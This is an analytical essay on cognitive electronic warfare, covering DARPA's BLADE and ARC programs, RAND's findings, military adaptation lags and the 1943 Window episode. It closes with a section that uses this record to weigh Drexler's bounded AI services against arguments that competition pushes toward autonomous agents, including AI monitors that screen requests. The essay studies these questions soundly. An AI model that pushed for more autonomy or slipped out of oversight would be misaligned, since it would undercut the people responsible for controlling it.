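People devised the updates at Eglin, in Baghdad and in Ukraine, and even a quick workshop usually needed days to produce one. Since at least 2011, the US military has paid for research on equipment that would work out its own answer to an unfamiliar signal during the mission. Vedula and colleagues call this cognitive electronic warfare, which they define as the use of machine learning to let aircraft learn, reprogram, adapt and counter threats in flight.

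### Three ways to answer a changed radar

In the earlier example, the library lists a radar at 900 to 1,100 pulses a second, and the radar's crew resets it from 1,000 to 1,300. Suppose the library also holds a jamming technique for this radar, which sends back false echoes in time with the radar's pulses.

Equipment that only looks up stored answers finds no match, so the jamming technique stays unused until somebody loads a new file.

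Adaptive equipment has the same library, plus rules about how a known signal might vary. Vedula and colleagues describe these rules as a decision tree that allows for changes such as minor damage to the enemy's antenna or deliberate tinkering with its circuits. The radar's frequency and pulse length still match the library, so the equipment can treat it as probably the same radar and retime the false echoes to 1,300 pulses a second. Engineers supplied both the countermeasure and the rule for adjusting it, so the equipment will respond the same way next time.

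Now suppose the enemy installs a software-defined radar that changes its frequency, pulse length and pulse rate every few seconds. The decision tree has no branch for this, but cognitive equipment can also assess the threat from the radar's behaviour. A transmitter that suddenly switches on, changes its waveform and keeps its main beam on the aircraft is probably dangerous, whatever its pulse rate. The equipment can look for a pattern in the frequency changes, jam the frequency it predicts will come next, and check whether the beam stays on the aircraft. If it does, the equipment tries something else. It stores the result so that its first attempt can be better the next time it detects the radar.

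Vedula and colleagues distinguish cognitive equipment from adaptive equipment by this ability to learn during use. Others use the terms differently, and some products advertised as cognitive may only choose among stored responses.

### The cognitive loop

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for the Pentagon's riskier research, described most of the process in its plan for a program called Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC). The first four steps below follow that description, and the fifth is learning.

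1. Sense: separate the unknown radar's signal from the hostile, friendly and neutral signals around it.
2. Characterise: work out what the radar is doing and how dangerous it is.
3. Choose a response: create and transmit a jamming signal meant to have a particular effect on the radar.
4. Observe: watch the radar's transmissions for signs of that effect.
5. Update: store the result and change what the equipment will try next.

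Learning by trial takes time, which an aircraft under attack may not have. If the equipment has six possible responses and needs five seconds to judge each one, it may take 30 seconds to find the one that works. A missile flying at a kilometre a second would cover 30 kilometres in that time. Stored data from earlier encounters can shorten the search by letting the equipment start with the response most likely to work.

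The equipment learns to do only one task. It might find a way no engineer had thought of to confuse a radar, but its designers decide what counts as success, such as making the radar lose the aircraft. It has no broad goals of its own, and it does not choose the mission or decide whether the war is worth fighting.

### DARPA's two programs

DARPA began with radio communications in its BLADE program. SAM Daily's *Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE)* (2011) reproduces an award notice for the program from February 2011. According to DARPA's *BLADE*, the program aimed to replace slow laboratory work on countermeasures with machine learning in the field.

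The best-known test came in 2016. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016) reports that Lockheed Martin and Raytheon put the learning software on a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft. During a series of flights, the system picked up signals from military radios, mobile phones and specialised data links. Lockheed said the system characterised and jammed adaptive communications. A company announcement, carried in RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016), said it did this "in minutes, not months".

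ARC applied the same idea to radars. BAE Systems' *New Intelligent EW System to Counter Evolving Radar Threats* (2014) announced that the company, which started work on ARC in 2013, would deliver a prototype in the second phase. A second team used Leidos software and Exelis jamming hardware. ASDNews' *Exelis, Leidos Continue Work to Counter Future Radar Threats* (2015) says that the team would test the two together in a laboratory.

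By 2016 BAE said it had countered advanced threats in a "closed-loop test environment", in which the simulated radar and the jammer react to each other. The next phase would test the software against the most advanced American radars, according to BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016). That phase brought BAE's share of the work to $35.5 million.

These announcements show that both programs produced working software and that BLADE flew. They omit how many unfamiliar signals the software encountered, how often it analysed them incorrectly and how often its jamming failed. Secrecy explains much of this omission, since an enemy could use the failure rates. One experiment that DARPA did describe was much simpler than combat. Researchers trained a neural network to recognise how a signal carried its information, for example by AM or FM, as in broadcast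 radio. Vedula and colleagues cite it as an example of programs that were still reporting results on simpler data.

Paul Tilghman, who managed the work at DARPA, was more optimistic. In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, he said both programs were being tested outside the laboratory and predicted the technology would be available in five to ten years. He apparently spoke in the late 2010s, so the ten years had not yet passed by late 2026.

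### What had reached service by late 2026

The Navy has the clearest plan to put such software on a combat aircraft, the EA-18G Growler, which specialises in jamming. Laporta's *Northrop Grumman wins contract for REAM program* (2018) reported a contract worth over $7.2 million to develop machine-learning algorithms for the Growler. A year later the Navy gave another company, Vadum, a five-year contract for the same project, Reactive Electronic Attack Measures (REAM). *Vadum to support EW project to counter waveform-agile enemy radar* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019) reported that the software was to recognise patterns in a radar's frequency shifts and devise ways to jam it in real time.

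Janes, the defence publisher, describes this software as part of an upgrade to the Growler that was still in development. NAVAIR, the Navy's aircraft command, reports that a squadron has used the Growler's new jamming pod in combat. But the learning software belongs to a different piece of equipment, so the pod's use in combat is not evidence that the software works.

The Air Force was at an earlier stage. In March 2021 it asked companies for cognitive technology for the F-15 that was at least mature enough to work as a laboratory model. In August 2026 it was still awarding development contracts. AirPro News' *USAF Awards AI Electronic Warfare Contract to Pacific Defense* (2026) describes one of them, a 12-month contract for AI-enabled airborne electronic warfare.

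Makers demonstrated several related products in 2026, but none of their announcements describes a jammer that learned a new response in flight:

- In the F-35 trial described earlier, engineers retrained Lockheed Martin's model on the ground between flights.
- BAE Systems (2026) flew a small prototype jammer whose software engineers can update quickly.
- L3Harris and Shield AI combined their software to steer drones around electronic threats. Taylor (2026), in *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI*, reported a simulation in March. By July the companies claimed a first live flight, in which the software redirected drones to safer areas, according to Soha's *L3Harris và Shield AI trình diễn hệ thống AI tự điều khiển*. The drones changed their routes, which is useful, but they did not devise new jamming.

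Adaptive equipment had made more progress. Vedula and colleagues write that aircraft had already begun to use it to resist jamming, including interference from their own equipment. The public record on fully cognitive equipment up to late 2026 contains research contracts, laboratory tests and a few flights, but no official report of a combat unit using it. Secret programs may be more advanced.

### RAND's case for learning on the aircraft

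The argument for reprogramming equipment during the mission is that a software-defined radar can change its waveform with every pulse, which defeats both libraries and decision trees. Analysts at home might recognise a new waveform, but their work takes far longer than the fight, and the aircraft may have lost its link to them. If a countermeasure is needed within seconds or minutes, the software that finds it must be on the aircraft.

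Vedula and colleagues considered one other way to recognise such radars. Each transmitter's hardware leaves slight traces in its signal, just as two makes of electronic keyboard sound slightly different when imitating a violin. Specialised sensors can sometimes detect these traces, and engineers can then program the receiver to filter for them. But this often takes months or years, and it may not work.

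The argument for cognitive equipment is strong against radars that vary their waveforms almost without limit. It is weaker against radars that choose from a preset list, as many modern radars did according to a 2018 review that Vedula and colleagues cite. Analysts could record much of the list, and adaptive equipment could then respond as fast as cognitive equipment. Werner Dahm, who chaired the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, said that there were "a surprising amount of benefits" from fairly simple adaptability. The faster opponents move beyond preset lists, the sooner the Air Force will need equipment that learns, but there is little public evidence on how fast they are doing so.

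Cognitive equipment would require several changes to the aircraft and to the organizations behind it, including better computers. A signal can change in nanoseconds, while the reconfigurable chips that suit this work take milliseconds to reprogram. DARPA's *Processor Reconfiguration for Wideband Spectrum Sensing* describes a program to build processors that reconfigure within 50 nanoseconds, which is 1/20,000 of a millisecond. Faster processors would mainly help detect and characterise signals. The equipment would also need more memory to store the signals it has encountered.

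Data may be harder to obtain. Vedula and colleagues quote a textbook's rule of thumb that 80% of the work on a learning system goes into collecting and preparing data. Recordings of enemy signals are often poor, late and unlabelled. Different aircraft also sort the same signal into slightly different categories. One specialist told RAND that loading data automatically into a comparison tool produced so many errors that people had to intervene.

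In a 2022 talk at WiSec, a wireless security conference, John Davies of DARPA argued that learning from labelled examples is less useful when the surroundings are highly uncertain. He saw promise in methods that can learn from few examples. Programmers could instead write rules based on interviews with experienced analysts, which is simpler and needs much less data. In a study of credit scoring, inexperienced users of machine learning struggled to beat such rules.

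The aircraft's software would have to change too. Engineers could add the learning software as an application on top of the existing flight program, but they might have to rework the application whenever the flight program changed. Vedula and colleagues prefer to rebuild the flight program from small parts that engineers can replace separately. That would take longer, but it would ease the ordinary code updates that now take years.

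Because so much is missing, they recommend using learning software outside the fighter cockpit first. It could search stored recordings for signals that analysts missed, or fly on reconnaissance aircraft such as the RC-135 Rivet Joint. Later it could analyze recordings that fighters bring home. They expect demand for human analysts to grow meanwhile, because the software has to learn from the libraries that analysts build.

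### What the reprogramming commanders say

In September 2023 Colonel Koslov, who then commanded the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, told reporters that a box that made its own decisions and reprogrammed itself was "pretty far away". Breaking Defense reported that he called cognitive electronic warfare more a "buzzword" than a reality for the near term, and said a person would have to stay in the loop until the technology was ready. His assessment is compatible with RAND's, which described what the Air Force would need rather than what it could already buy.

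Colonel Fenner succeeded him in July 2024 and was still in command in June 2026 (Canales, 2026, *350th Spectrum Warfare Group change of command*). Fenner wanted faster reprogramming than Koslov did. In DefenseScoop's *‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming* (2024), he said that three hours was "not fast enough for me", and he refused to set a new target because people might relax once they had met it. He wanted software to replace some of the people who handle data between the aircraft and the reprogramming centre. That would speed up the central process, but the equipment on the aircraft would still have to wait for an update.

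A few months later Fenner told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he had not yet seen the onboard software he hoped for, which would pick out unfamiliar signals for his staff. Even that software would do only the first part of the cognitive loop.

By September 2025 the Air Force's Spectrum Warfare Wing had halved the time it needed to reprogram some of its jamming signals. Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) describes how staff did this by building a signal, testing it, refining it and analysing it again. Senior officers who visited in March 2026 watched airmen check mission data files, according to DVIDS's *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing* (2026).

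Breaking Defense's *'All about time'* (2025) reports that the Army's reprogramming team was building an AI tool to let deployed soldiers do some of the reprogramming. This could shorten the wait for an answer from home, but a soldier would still be making the change.

### Testing equipment that keeps changing

If equipment learns in flight, the version that flies next week may differ from the one engineers tested. Vedula and colleagues point out that copies on different aircraft could also learn different things, so one might classify a transmitter as a threat while another does not. After one mission, a squadron of 24 aircraft could have 24 different untested versions.

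They expect most of these differences to be small, since fighters that fly together would normally exchange data. But sharing data can spread mistakes. If one aircraft wrongly learns that a missile radar is harmless and passes this on, the whole formation may lose the warning.

On test ranges, engineers have to imitate unknown enemy radars with American signal generators, which leave their own hardware traces in the signals. Self-reprogramming equipment might learn to recognise the generators instead of the radars, do well in every test, and then fail in combat.

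Vedula and colleagues want realistic trials on the range and more support for the people who run them. Engineers could also limit when the equipment learns. If they retrain the software only between flights, as Lockheed did with the F-35, they can check each version before it flies, but the crew has to survive the first encounter with a new threat without an update. Alternatively, engineers could let the equipment adjust itself in flight within fixed limits and test its behaviour at those limits. This is practical for a few settings, such as power and timing, but much harder for a system that can generate entirely new waveforms.

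### When the enemy hides the effect or fakes it

The equipment can learn only if it can tell whether its jamming worked, but it cannot see the enemy's screen. Both DARPA programs planned to infer this from changes in the enemy's transmissions. For example, a radar that has lost an aircraft may start searching again. But a radar crew may also turn the beam away even if the jamming failed, either because another radar has taken over or to trick the jammer.

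Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a new jamming technique has an even chance of working. A radar that has lost the aircraft turns its beam away 90% of the time, and an unaffected radar does so 30% of the time for other reasons. If the beam turns away, the chance that the jamming worked is

- 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

Now suppose the crew expects this kind of jammer and turns the beam away 80% of the time even when the jamming has failed. The same calculation gives a 53% probability that the jamming worked, so the beam turning away provides almost no information. If the equipment's software still uses the old figure of 30%, it will record a useless technique as a probable success.

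Range tests can help, because engineers can compare a radar's transmissions with what its operators see. ARC's third phase, against American radars, offered a chance to do this, although enemy crews may behave differently. Vedula and colleagues also recommend combining signals from several receivers that observe the same radar from different positions. This could expose some tricks, but engineers still have to work out how separate aircraft would share and coordinate the data.

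An enemy could also mislead the equipment before a battle. Vedula and colleagues suggest that cognitive equipment might recognise radar operators by their habits, such as running a test at the same time every day. Operators who knew this could establish a false habit, such as pointing a missile radar at patrol aircraft every morning for months without firing, until the software learned to treat the radar as harmless.

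Public accounts of ARC and BLADE describe no test against an opponent who was trying to mislead the software, so it is hard to say how serious this weakness is. The textbook that Vedula and colleagues quote lists model security among the problems that existing test methods do not handle well. As a precaution, the equipment could be allowed to add warnings by itself, while only people could remove them. This would defeat the false habit, though the enemy could still wear crews down with false alarms. Analysts could also review what the equipment had learned before copying it to other aircraft.

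### Who approves a new response

The commanders who now approve each new file could not do the same for a response that the equipment invents and uses within seconds.

Tilghman told AFCEA that electronic warfare was a good place to let AI act by itself because the AI would not control a lethal weapon. He argued that a bad decision had small consequences, since the system could correct it almost immediately. That is reasonable for a jammer that tries one technique against a distant radar and then switches to another, but less convincing when a missile is already in flight and the aircraft may be shot down if the system wastes a few seconds. Mistakes can also harm friendly forces, as American troops in Iraq found when jammers cut off the troops' own radios.

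Tilghman himself accepted full autonomy only "within the right constrained profile". A commander could approve limits before take-off instead of approving each response. These might cover which frequencies the equipment may jam, how much power it may use and where it must stay silent. The crew could also keep a switch that returns it to the stored library. Tighter limits are easier to test and approve, but very tight ones would leave the equipment able to do little more than an adaptive system can with its stored answers.

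## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Equipment that learns in flight has almost no combat record, so any comparison is based mainly on updates that people made. An empty cell in the table means no usable figure is public. Most entries for pace and lag are estimates by people who took part.

| Case | Tool | Enemy's pace | Adaptation lag | Could new data or settings answer the decisive change? | Measured outcome | Evidence |
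|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force threat libraries | Warning receivers and jammers | Decades in the past; seconds to minutes for the newest radars, by forecast | About 7 months for data; nearly 2 years for code | Usually in the past; not for software-defined radars | | Experts' estimates |
| F-35 | Mission data | | Days or weeks to add one radar | Apparently, for the SA-20 | | Officials' statements, trials, audits |
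| Jammers in Iraq | Radio jammers | Weeks | Months | No: wires and pressure plates | | Makers' and soldiers' accounts |
| All bomb defences in Iraq | Armour, jammers, detectors | A few months | Months, by JIEDDO's account | No | Attacks per casualty rose from 5 to 20 | Official figures that disagree |
| Bomb defences in Afghanistan | Rollers, detectors, armour | | | No: offset charges, low-metal bombs | No fall in the detonation rate, 2006–2014 | 94,679 records; update dates secret |
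| Ukrainian jammers | Radio jammers | Weeks to a few months | Over 2 years to get gun turrets to some units | No: cable drones | | Soldiers' and makers' accounts |
| Ukrainian interceptors | Interceptor drones | | About 3 months, for a partial recovery | No: jet drones | Stopped 60% of jet drones in early September 2026, 77% by October | Mainly the military's own counts |
| Excalibur | Satellite-guided shell | | More than 9 months | | Hit rate fell from 55% to 6% | Confidential study, reported in the press |
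| Learning jammers | Software that devises its own jamming | | Minutes, in one company's trial | | | Company announcements |

Only the row for all bomb defences in Iraq has entries for pace, lag and outcome, and one row is not enough to calculate how much harm a shorter lag prevents.

### Where the lag yardstick misleads

Measured by L/T, the Air Force has no up-to-date countermeasure about 6% of the time against a radar that changes once every ten years, while the early jammers in Iraq were never up to date.

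The same calculation is too pessimistic for the defences against bombs in Iraq as a whole. Officials said that protective equipment sometimes seemed less effective after a few months (taken here as three), and JIEDDO aimed to find and develop an answer in 4 to 12 months. By this calculation, even if JIEDDO had met every target, each answer would have arrived after the enemy's next change, so troops would never have had a current defence. Yet on Shell's figures, the average attack eventually caused only a quarter as many casualties as before.

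The yardstick fails here because most changes weaken a defence without destroying it. If the lag is 12 months and the enemy changes every three months, four changes are unanswered at any time. If each removes a tenth of the original protection, troops have lost about 40% of it. The protection lost to a typical change therefore matters as much as the ratio of the lag to the time between changes, but nobody has published a measure of that loss.

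A single figure for lag also hides differences between units. Suppose the enemy changes every six months, and half the brigades get each countermeasure after one month and the rest after twelve. The faster half lack a current countermeasure 17% of the time and the slower half always lack one, so the average across all brigades is 58%. The average lag of six and a half months would wrongly suggest that no brigade is ever covered.

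The interval between enemy changes also depends partly on the defence. The Irish Republican Army adapted the Memopark, a pocket timer for parking meters, to set off its bombs. Trebbi and colleagues write that it then developed no new timer for years, because the Memopark was easy to buy and hard for the security forces to trace. An enemy may change slowly because nothing forces him to. A good countermeasure can provoke quicker changes, so the ratio may get worse just as the defence starts to work.

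### Changing the data and changing the tool

When engineers could counter an enemy's change by editing data, they usually needed days to months. New code or hardware more often took months to years. In the wartime cases, countering the enemy's most damaging moves usually required different equipment. This is partly the enemy's choice, since a bomber who finds that jammers block every frequency he tries has good reason to stop detonating bombs by radio.

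Russia's Starlink-guided drones are the weakest fit for this pattern. Ukraine countered them in about three months without building anything. Changing data can also be slow. The Air Force takes six months on average to change mission data, twice as long as Ukraine needed to recover part of its defence against jet drones.

The distinction still helps predict which organization has to act and what it will need, but it is a poor predictor of how many weeks the update will take. That depends heavily on whether someone already has a suitable solution.

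### Beating a method and beating the enemy

The jammers in Iraq made radio-controlled bombs much less common, but the total number of bombings doubled. In Afghanistan, better detectors did not lower the national detonation rate. A force that counts only the attacks its tool was built to stop will therefore tend to overestimate its progress.

Panjwai, the Afghan district where troops combined technology with foot patrols and development aid, is the main exception. Trebbi and colleagues estimate from 6,673 records there that the chance of a bomb exploding fell by about three percentage points a year. The number of attacks fell later. Villagers could report a bomb without knowing what kind of trigger it had, so bombers could not avoid being reported by switching triggers. This may be why troops in Panjwai succeeded against both the bombs and the insurgents.

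### Devising an answer and delivering it

In the cases of Ukraine's cable drones, the file that nobody loaded at Red Flag and the upgrade to the Warlock-S jammer, much of the delay came after somebody had devised a solution, so devising solutions faster would have done little to protect the troops.

Spreading a countermeasure from one unit to another is a separate problem from getting it out of a laboratory. The military scholar Meir Finkel considers the rapid spread of combat lessons one of the things that make an army flexible, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Adapt Innovate and Adapt Some More*. His research concerns land warfare, and the point applies to a Ukrainian brigade that solves a problem neighbouring brigades still have.

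The F-35's flight software fits the pattern least well. Its developers needed at least 13 test versions of one release, so most of the delay seems to have come from writing code that worked. Faster delivery would not have helped the pilots, because the software was not finished.

### Experts at the centre and troops at the front

People close to the fighting hear about a problem sooner and can try a solution the same week. The two specialists in Baghdad had this advantage, as do the engineers in Ukrainian workshops, but the American manufacturers of Excalibur did not.

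David Barno, a retired American general, and the scholar Nora Bensahel describe a similar split in the US Army's record in Iraq and Afghanistan. Greenwald (2021), reviewing their book *Adaptation Under Fire*, reports that they rate soldiers and junior leaders well and the institution poorly. Apache helicopter crews changed their tactics to give troops close support, while the Army and Marines were slow to accept the mine-resistant MRAP vehicle. A possible exception is the 2006 counterinsurgency manual, which General David Petraeus produced in record time by bypassing the bureaucracy.

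Front-line units cannot handle every countermeasure themselves, since no company commander could have bought and shipped thousands of MRAP armoured trucks. Central organizations can also compare reports from many places and check that one unit's fix does not jam another unit's radios.

Russia's cable drones are the hardest case to square with the advantage of being near the front. Russia has the more centralized system, yet it was the first to use these drones in large numbers, while Ukraine's workshops could not quickly supply a whole army. Being near the front therefore helps most with noticing a change and trying out responses, and less once the army needs thousands of copies.

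### A test from the night air war of 1943

Barno and Bensahel studied two of the same wars, so their agreement is only a partial check. A better check is the older contest between British bombers and Germany's night defences. Murray's *Military Adaptation in War* (2009), a study for the Pentagon, describes how the defences recovered after the bombers blinded German radar.

On 24 July 1943, British crews dropped clouds of aluminium strips over Hamburg, code-named Window and cut to a length that gave the same radar echo as a bomber. German radars on the ground and in night fighters used the same frequency, so strips of one length worked against both. Britain lost only 1.5% of the bombers it sent on that raid.

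The Germans first changed their tactics. Day fighters attacked over the target by the light of searchlights and burning buildings, and night fighters flew with the bomber stream instead of waiting for ground stations to direct them to individual bombers. Both methods were in use by mid-August. British bomber losses rose to 4% by the fourth Hamburg raid and to 6.7% in the 17 August attack on the rocket research station at Peenemünde. The targets and conditions differed, so the new tactics may not explain the whole rise.

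New equipment took longer. German scientists had been developing a radar called SN2, whose longer wavelength let it detect aircraft despite the strips, and were about to abandon it when Window appeared. By early November factories had made 300 sets, but maintenance crews had fitted only 49 to aircraft, and only 12 were operational by the end of the month. Reliable sets began to arrive in January.

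Much of the German response to Window matches the later cases. Window defeated the radars, but German pilots found other ways to reach the bombers. This tactical answer took about three weeks, while the new radar took about six months, even though work on it had already begun. Months after Hamburg, most of the finished sets were still not in working aircraft.

The British side of the contest shows that contact with the front does not guarantee that a force will learn of an enemy's new tactic. In the summer of 1943, German night fighters began to carry upward-firing cannon to attack from below, where British crews could not see them. A few crews reported this, but Murray writes that the officers who debriefed them refused to believe it. RAF intelligence remained unaware of the tactic into the winter.

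The British case also differs from the later ones in that a countermeasure endangered the crews it was meant to protect. British bombers carried a device called Monica, which warned of approaching fighters. The Germans recovered one from a crashed bomber and built a receiver, Flensburg, that led their fighters to any aircraft using Monica. Installing Monica in more bombers would then have put more crews in danger.

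Murray thinks that how a force treats evidence in peacetime largely determines how well it adapts in war. He argues that most forces try to make the war fit their earlier assumptions and change only after heavy losses. For example, the RAF had not acknowledged how badly its bombers found their targets. If Murray is right, an air force that practises only loading new files should expect trouble with the other steps when a war starts. That is plausible, but the cases in the table cannot confirm it because none of them compares forces with different peacetime habits.

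Murray's account of another army shows the same split between troops and higher command that Barno and Bensahel describe. In the 1973 war, Israeli soldiers learned quickly in combat, while the command responsible for the Suez front gave its divisions little clear direction. However, Murray already knew how each campaign had ended when he chose to study it, and Greenwald calls Barno and Bensahel's choice of examples "necessarily selective".

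### Which cases become public

Governments have good reason to hide a countermeasure that works. Britain held back Window for 18 months because it feared Germany would copy it. Auditors and reporters also look for programs in trouble, and a quick fix to a data file gives outsiders little to write about.

The public record can make a force look much worse than it is if failures become public more often than successes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a force answers 80 of 100 enemy changes promptly and fails on the other 20. If one in ten successes and nine in ten failures become public, outsiders will know of 8 successes and 18 failures. They will conclude that the force fails 69% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

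Companies and commanders create the opposite bias by announcing their successes, but the two biases need not cancel out. Sources also give very different estimates of how long it takes to update the F-35's flight software. The specialists who spoke to Vedula and colleagues said an average update takes six months of programming and six of testing, while the Pentagon's testing office reported 45 months and more for one version. Both may be right, since the specialists were describing ordinary updates and the testing office a troubled one.

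This bias most weakens the finding that the enemy's decisive changes usually called for different equipment, because changes countered with new data are the least likely to become public. It has less effect on the evidence that delivering a countermeasure can take longer than inventing it, because that evidence compares steps within a single case, though it does not show how often this happens. The bias affects the Afghan bomb records least, because they include the bombs that troops found as well as those that exploded.

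The people who write the updates all have to work with incomplete reports. Many of the British crews who met the upward-firing cannon did not return to report it, so the RAF heard too little about an effective weapon. In Iraq, by contrast, there was usually no record when a jammer worked.

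## What the record implies for AI defences

Developers who update a chatbot's filter whenever attackers get past it could instead give that job to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own actions. Researchers debated the general version of this choice before chatbots were widely used, and both sides wrote about military competition.

### Drexler's collection of services

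In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that people could get what they want from advanced AI without building a general agent. He proposed a collection of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could grow to cover tasks that nobody had planned for. If the collection can do whatever a general agent could, he argued, companies and armed forces have little practical reason to build the agent, which would be harder to make and more dangerous.

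In his account, developers define what a service should do, build, test and deploy it, then collect feedback and upgrade it, and the service does not rewrite itself. This resembles the military arrangement, in which an organization updates tools that don't adapt on their own, except that AI would gradually take over much of the organization's work.

Drexler accepts that in fast tactical work against adversaries, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares, anyone who insists on human decisions may lose. But he thinks people can keep control of strategy, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a list of excellent options. A leader who is short of time can choose from the list by instinct, or approve in advance a plan that allows instant reactions.

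He relies on preparation against hostile AI. Some AI systems would design attacks and others would design defences, in simulations that favour the attackers. The defenders would then deploy the best defences with resources to spare, watch for anyone acquiring dangerous physical means, and intervene if necessary. The plan assumes that the defenders get powerful AI services before hostile agents exist, and that nobody stops them from preparing.

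### The case for agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such restraint would not survive competition. By "tool AI" he means a system that only provides information for people to act on, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route but leaves the driving to a person. He expects both markets and armed forces to penalise systems that cannot act.

He first argues that if people account for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can become at most twice as fast. The same limit applies to any slow step. For an average update to the F-16's code, instant programming would still leave a year of testing.

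Gwern's second argument is that a program that learns only from a fixed set of examples may fail in situations the examples leave out. He mentions that programs trained on records of human Go games could have serious difficulty with sequences of moves so bad that no human in the records had played them. A program that explores the game for itself will have met such positions and learned how to respond. He expects competition to expose these gaps quickly. An enemy who keeps a radar mode in reserve deliberately creates such a gap in the other side's library.

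Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow the adoption of agents, but he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman agent. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. Choosing which services to use on an unfamiliar problem takes a broad understanding of the world. A service that could do this and carry out long plans might be much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

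Ngo also expected companies to remove people who could no longer improve on the AI's advice. They might then give the resulting system an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

### After large language models

Drexler's critics had a somewhat stronger case once developers began to build foundation models, which they train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The forum post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after his report, still accepts much of the report but criticises it for neglecting such models. The post's author had understood the report to describe developers training a separate model from scratch for each task.

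Drexler restated his proposal for language models in an essay also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. By June 2025 he was writing in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. On this view, a model may have very broad abilities and still do one bounded job at a time. He argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that structured workflows can steer highly capable AI without "autonomous agents pursuing their own agendas".

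The critics doubt that the jobs will stay bounded. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Developers also want agents, because their customers do. Another critic writes in a forum comment, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, that anyone who had built safe general AI out of tools could probably build a dangerous agent by the same methods.

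Drexler had accepted part of this in 2019, when he wrote that AI services would make agents easier to build and that somebody would probably build them unless others prevented it. The post *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recommends his work but lists when people might still want agents as one of the questions he leaves underexplored.

Events have partly supported each side. In *My agents are working* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services instead of one inscrutable agent. But as Clark's title suggests, agents were also in everyday use by then.

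### When people and fixed tools are enough

A supporter of Drexler might conclude from the military record that fixed tools are good enough if people keep them current. The record supports this when enemies change slowly and in ways the tools were designed to handle. The Air Force's threat libraries worked for decades under those conditions, even though updates took months.

A chatbot's filter could do equally well against people who mostly vary old methods, since its developers can retrain it on new examples. But if the filter reads only text, retraining won't enable it to check images, and the developers will need another tool. Most of the damaging changes in Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine also required new tools. Developers could get some idea of which kind of change they mostly face by counting how many past attacks they countered with retraining alone.

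Drexler's service for developing services is meant to build the missing tool. If it could do in a day what takes engineers months, it would remove one large cause of delay. Testing and approval would still take time, and so would recognising that the old tool no longer dealt with the main danger. None of the military cases shows how well AI would recognise this, because people always did it.

### Speed without general goals

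Slow updates are also weak evidence that defenders need general agents. In the RAND study for the Air Force, Vedula and colleagues compared the existing update process with rapid data updates and with cognitive electronic warfare in two imagined operations, one against air defences in Kaliningrad and one in the Arctic. The equipment keeps the same job under all three options, including the cognitive version, which learns in flight.

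A system's speed of action, ability to learn and breadth of goals can therefore vary separately. A defensive missile system can react in seconds without learning anything. Lockheed Martin's emitter model for the F-35 learned from new data within minutes, but engineers decided when to retrain it. The staff of the Pentagon's counter-bomb agency had the broadest goals of the three and often took months to act.

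Gwern's argument about speed is a good reason to let a defensive tool act before a person has checked its decision. Drexler accepts this for tactical work. For example, an AI monitor could stop a suspicious request at once, and staff could review it the next morning. The monitor would not need any goal beyond screening requests.

Many of Gwern's examples of useful agency are just as narrow. An image-recognition program may do better if it chooses which part of a picture to examine closely, or selects the training pictures it would learn most from, but it still only recognises images. Drexler regards learning by trial and reward as compatible with bounded services, so he and Gwern disagree less about such programs than the titles of their papers suggest.

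The critics have a better case when the enemy switches methods. A jammer that learned to block every new radio signal within a second would still be useless against a bomb triggered by wire. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that writing special-purpose software for every task in the economy would take so long that some of the tasks would change before the work was finished. Software that could take up new tasks by itself would then have a great advantage. The Pentagon's joint jammer is a fair example of the delay, since it reached operational testing years after bombers had begun to give up radio triggers.

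### The general agents in the military cases

People noticed these switches and decided how to respond. Soldiers improvised a glow-plug decoy against infrared bombs, and German pilots found ways to fight without their blinded radar, although their equipment was not built for these problems. People can also see that a job has stopped mattering, argue with their superiors and start doing something else. Because these defences relied on people, who are general agents, the record provides no evidence that a defence can work without general agents.

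Drexler's supporters could answer that these organizations were built like a collection of services. In the Air Force, analysts, programmers, testers and maintenance crews each have a limited job, and none could run the whole process alone. This is good evidence that limited roles can add up to a broad capability. But a tester who finds a problem outside his job can call someone about it, while a bounded program might just carry on.

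Handing work from one specialist to another caused trouble even among people. The file that was not loaded at Red Flag and the counter-bomb agency's duplicated training projects both fit Ngo's view that combining limited parts is itself a hard task, although a single agent might have made other mistakes.

Drexler's proposal also relies on general agents, because it keeps people in charge of goals and oversight. No one has yet tested how many of these people AI could replace. Gwern expects fewer people to be needed over time. He points to chess played by teams of a human and a computer. The humans at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes.

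Chess, however, is an easy case for replacing people because its rules and aim never change. In the military cases, people contributed most when the enemy had in effect changed the rules or the aim. A defender could therefore hand routine updates to AI much sooner than decisions about what the defence is for.

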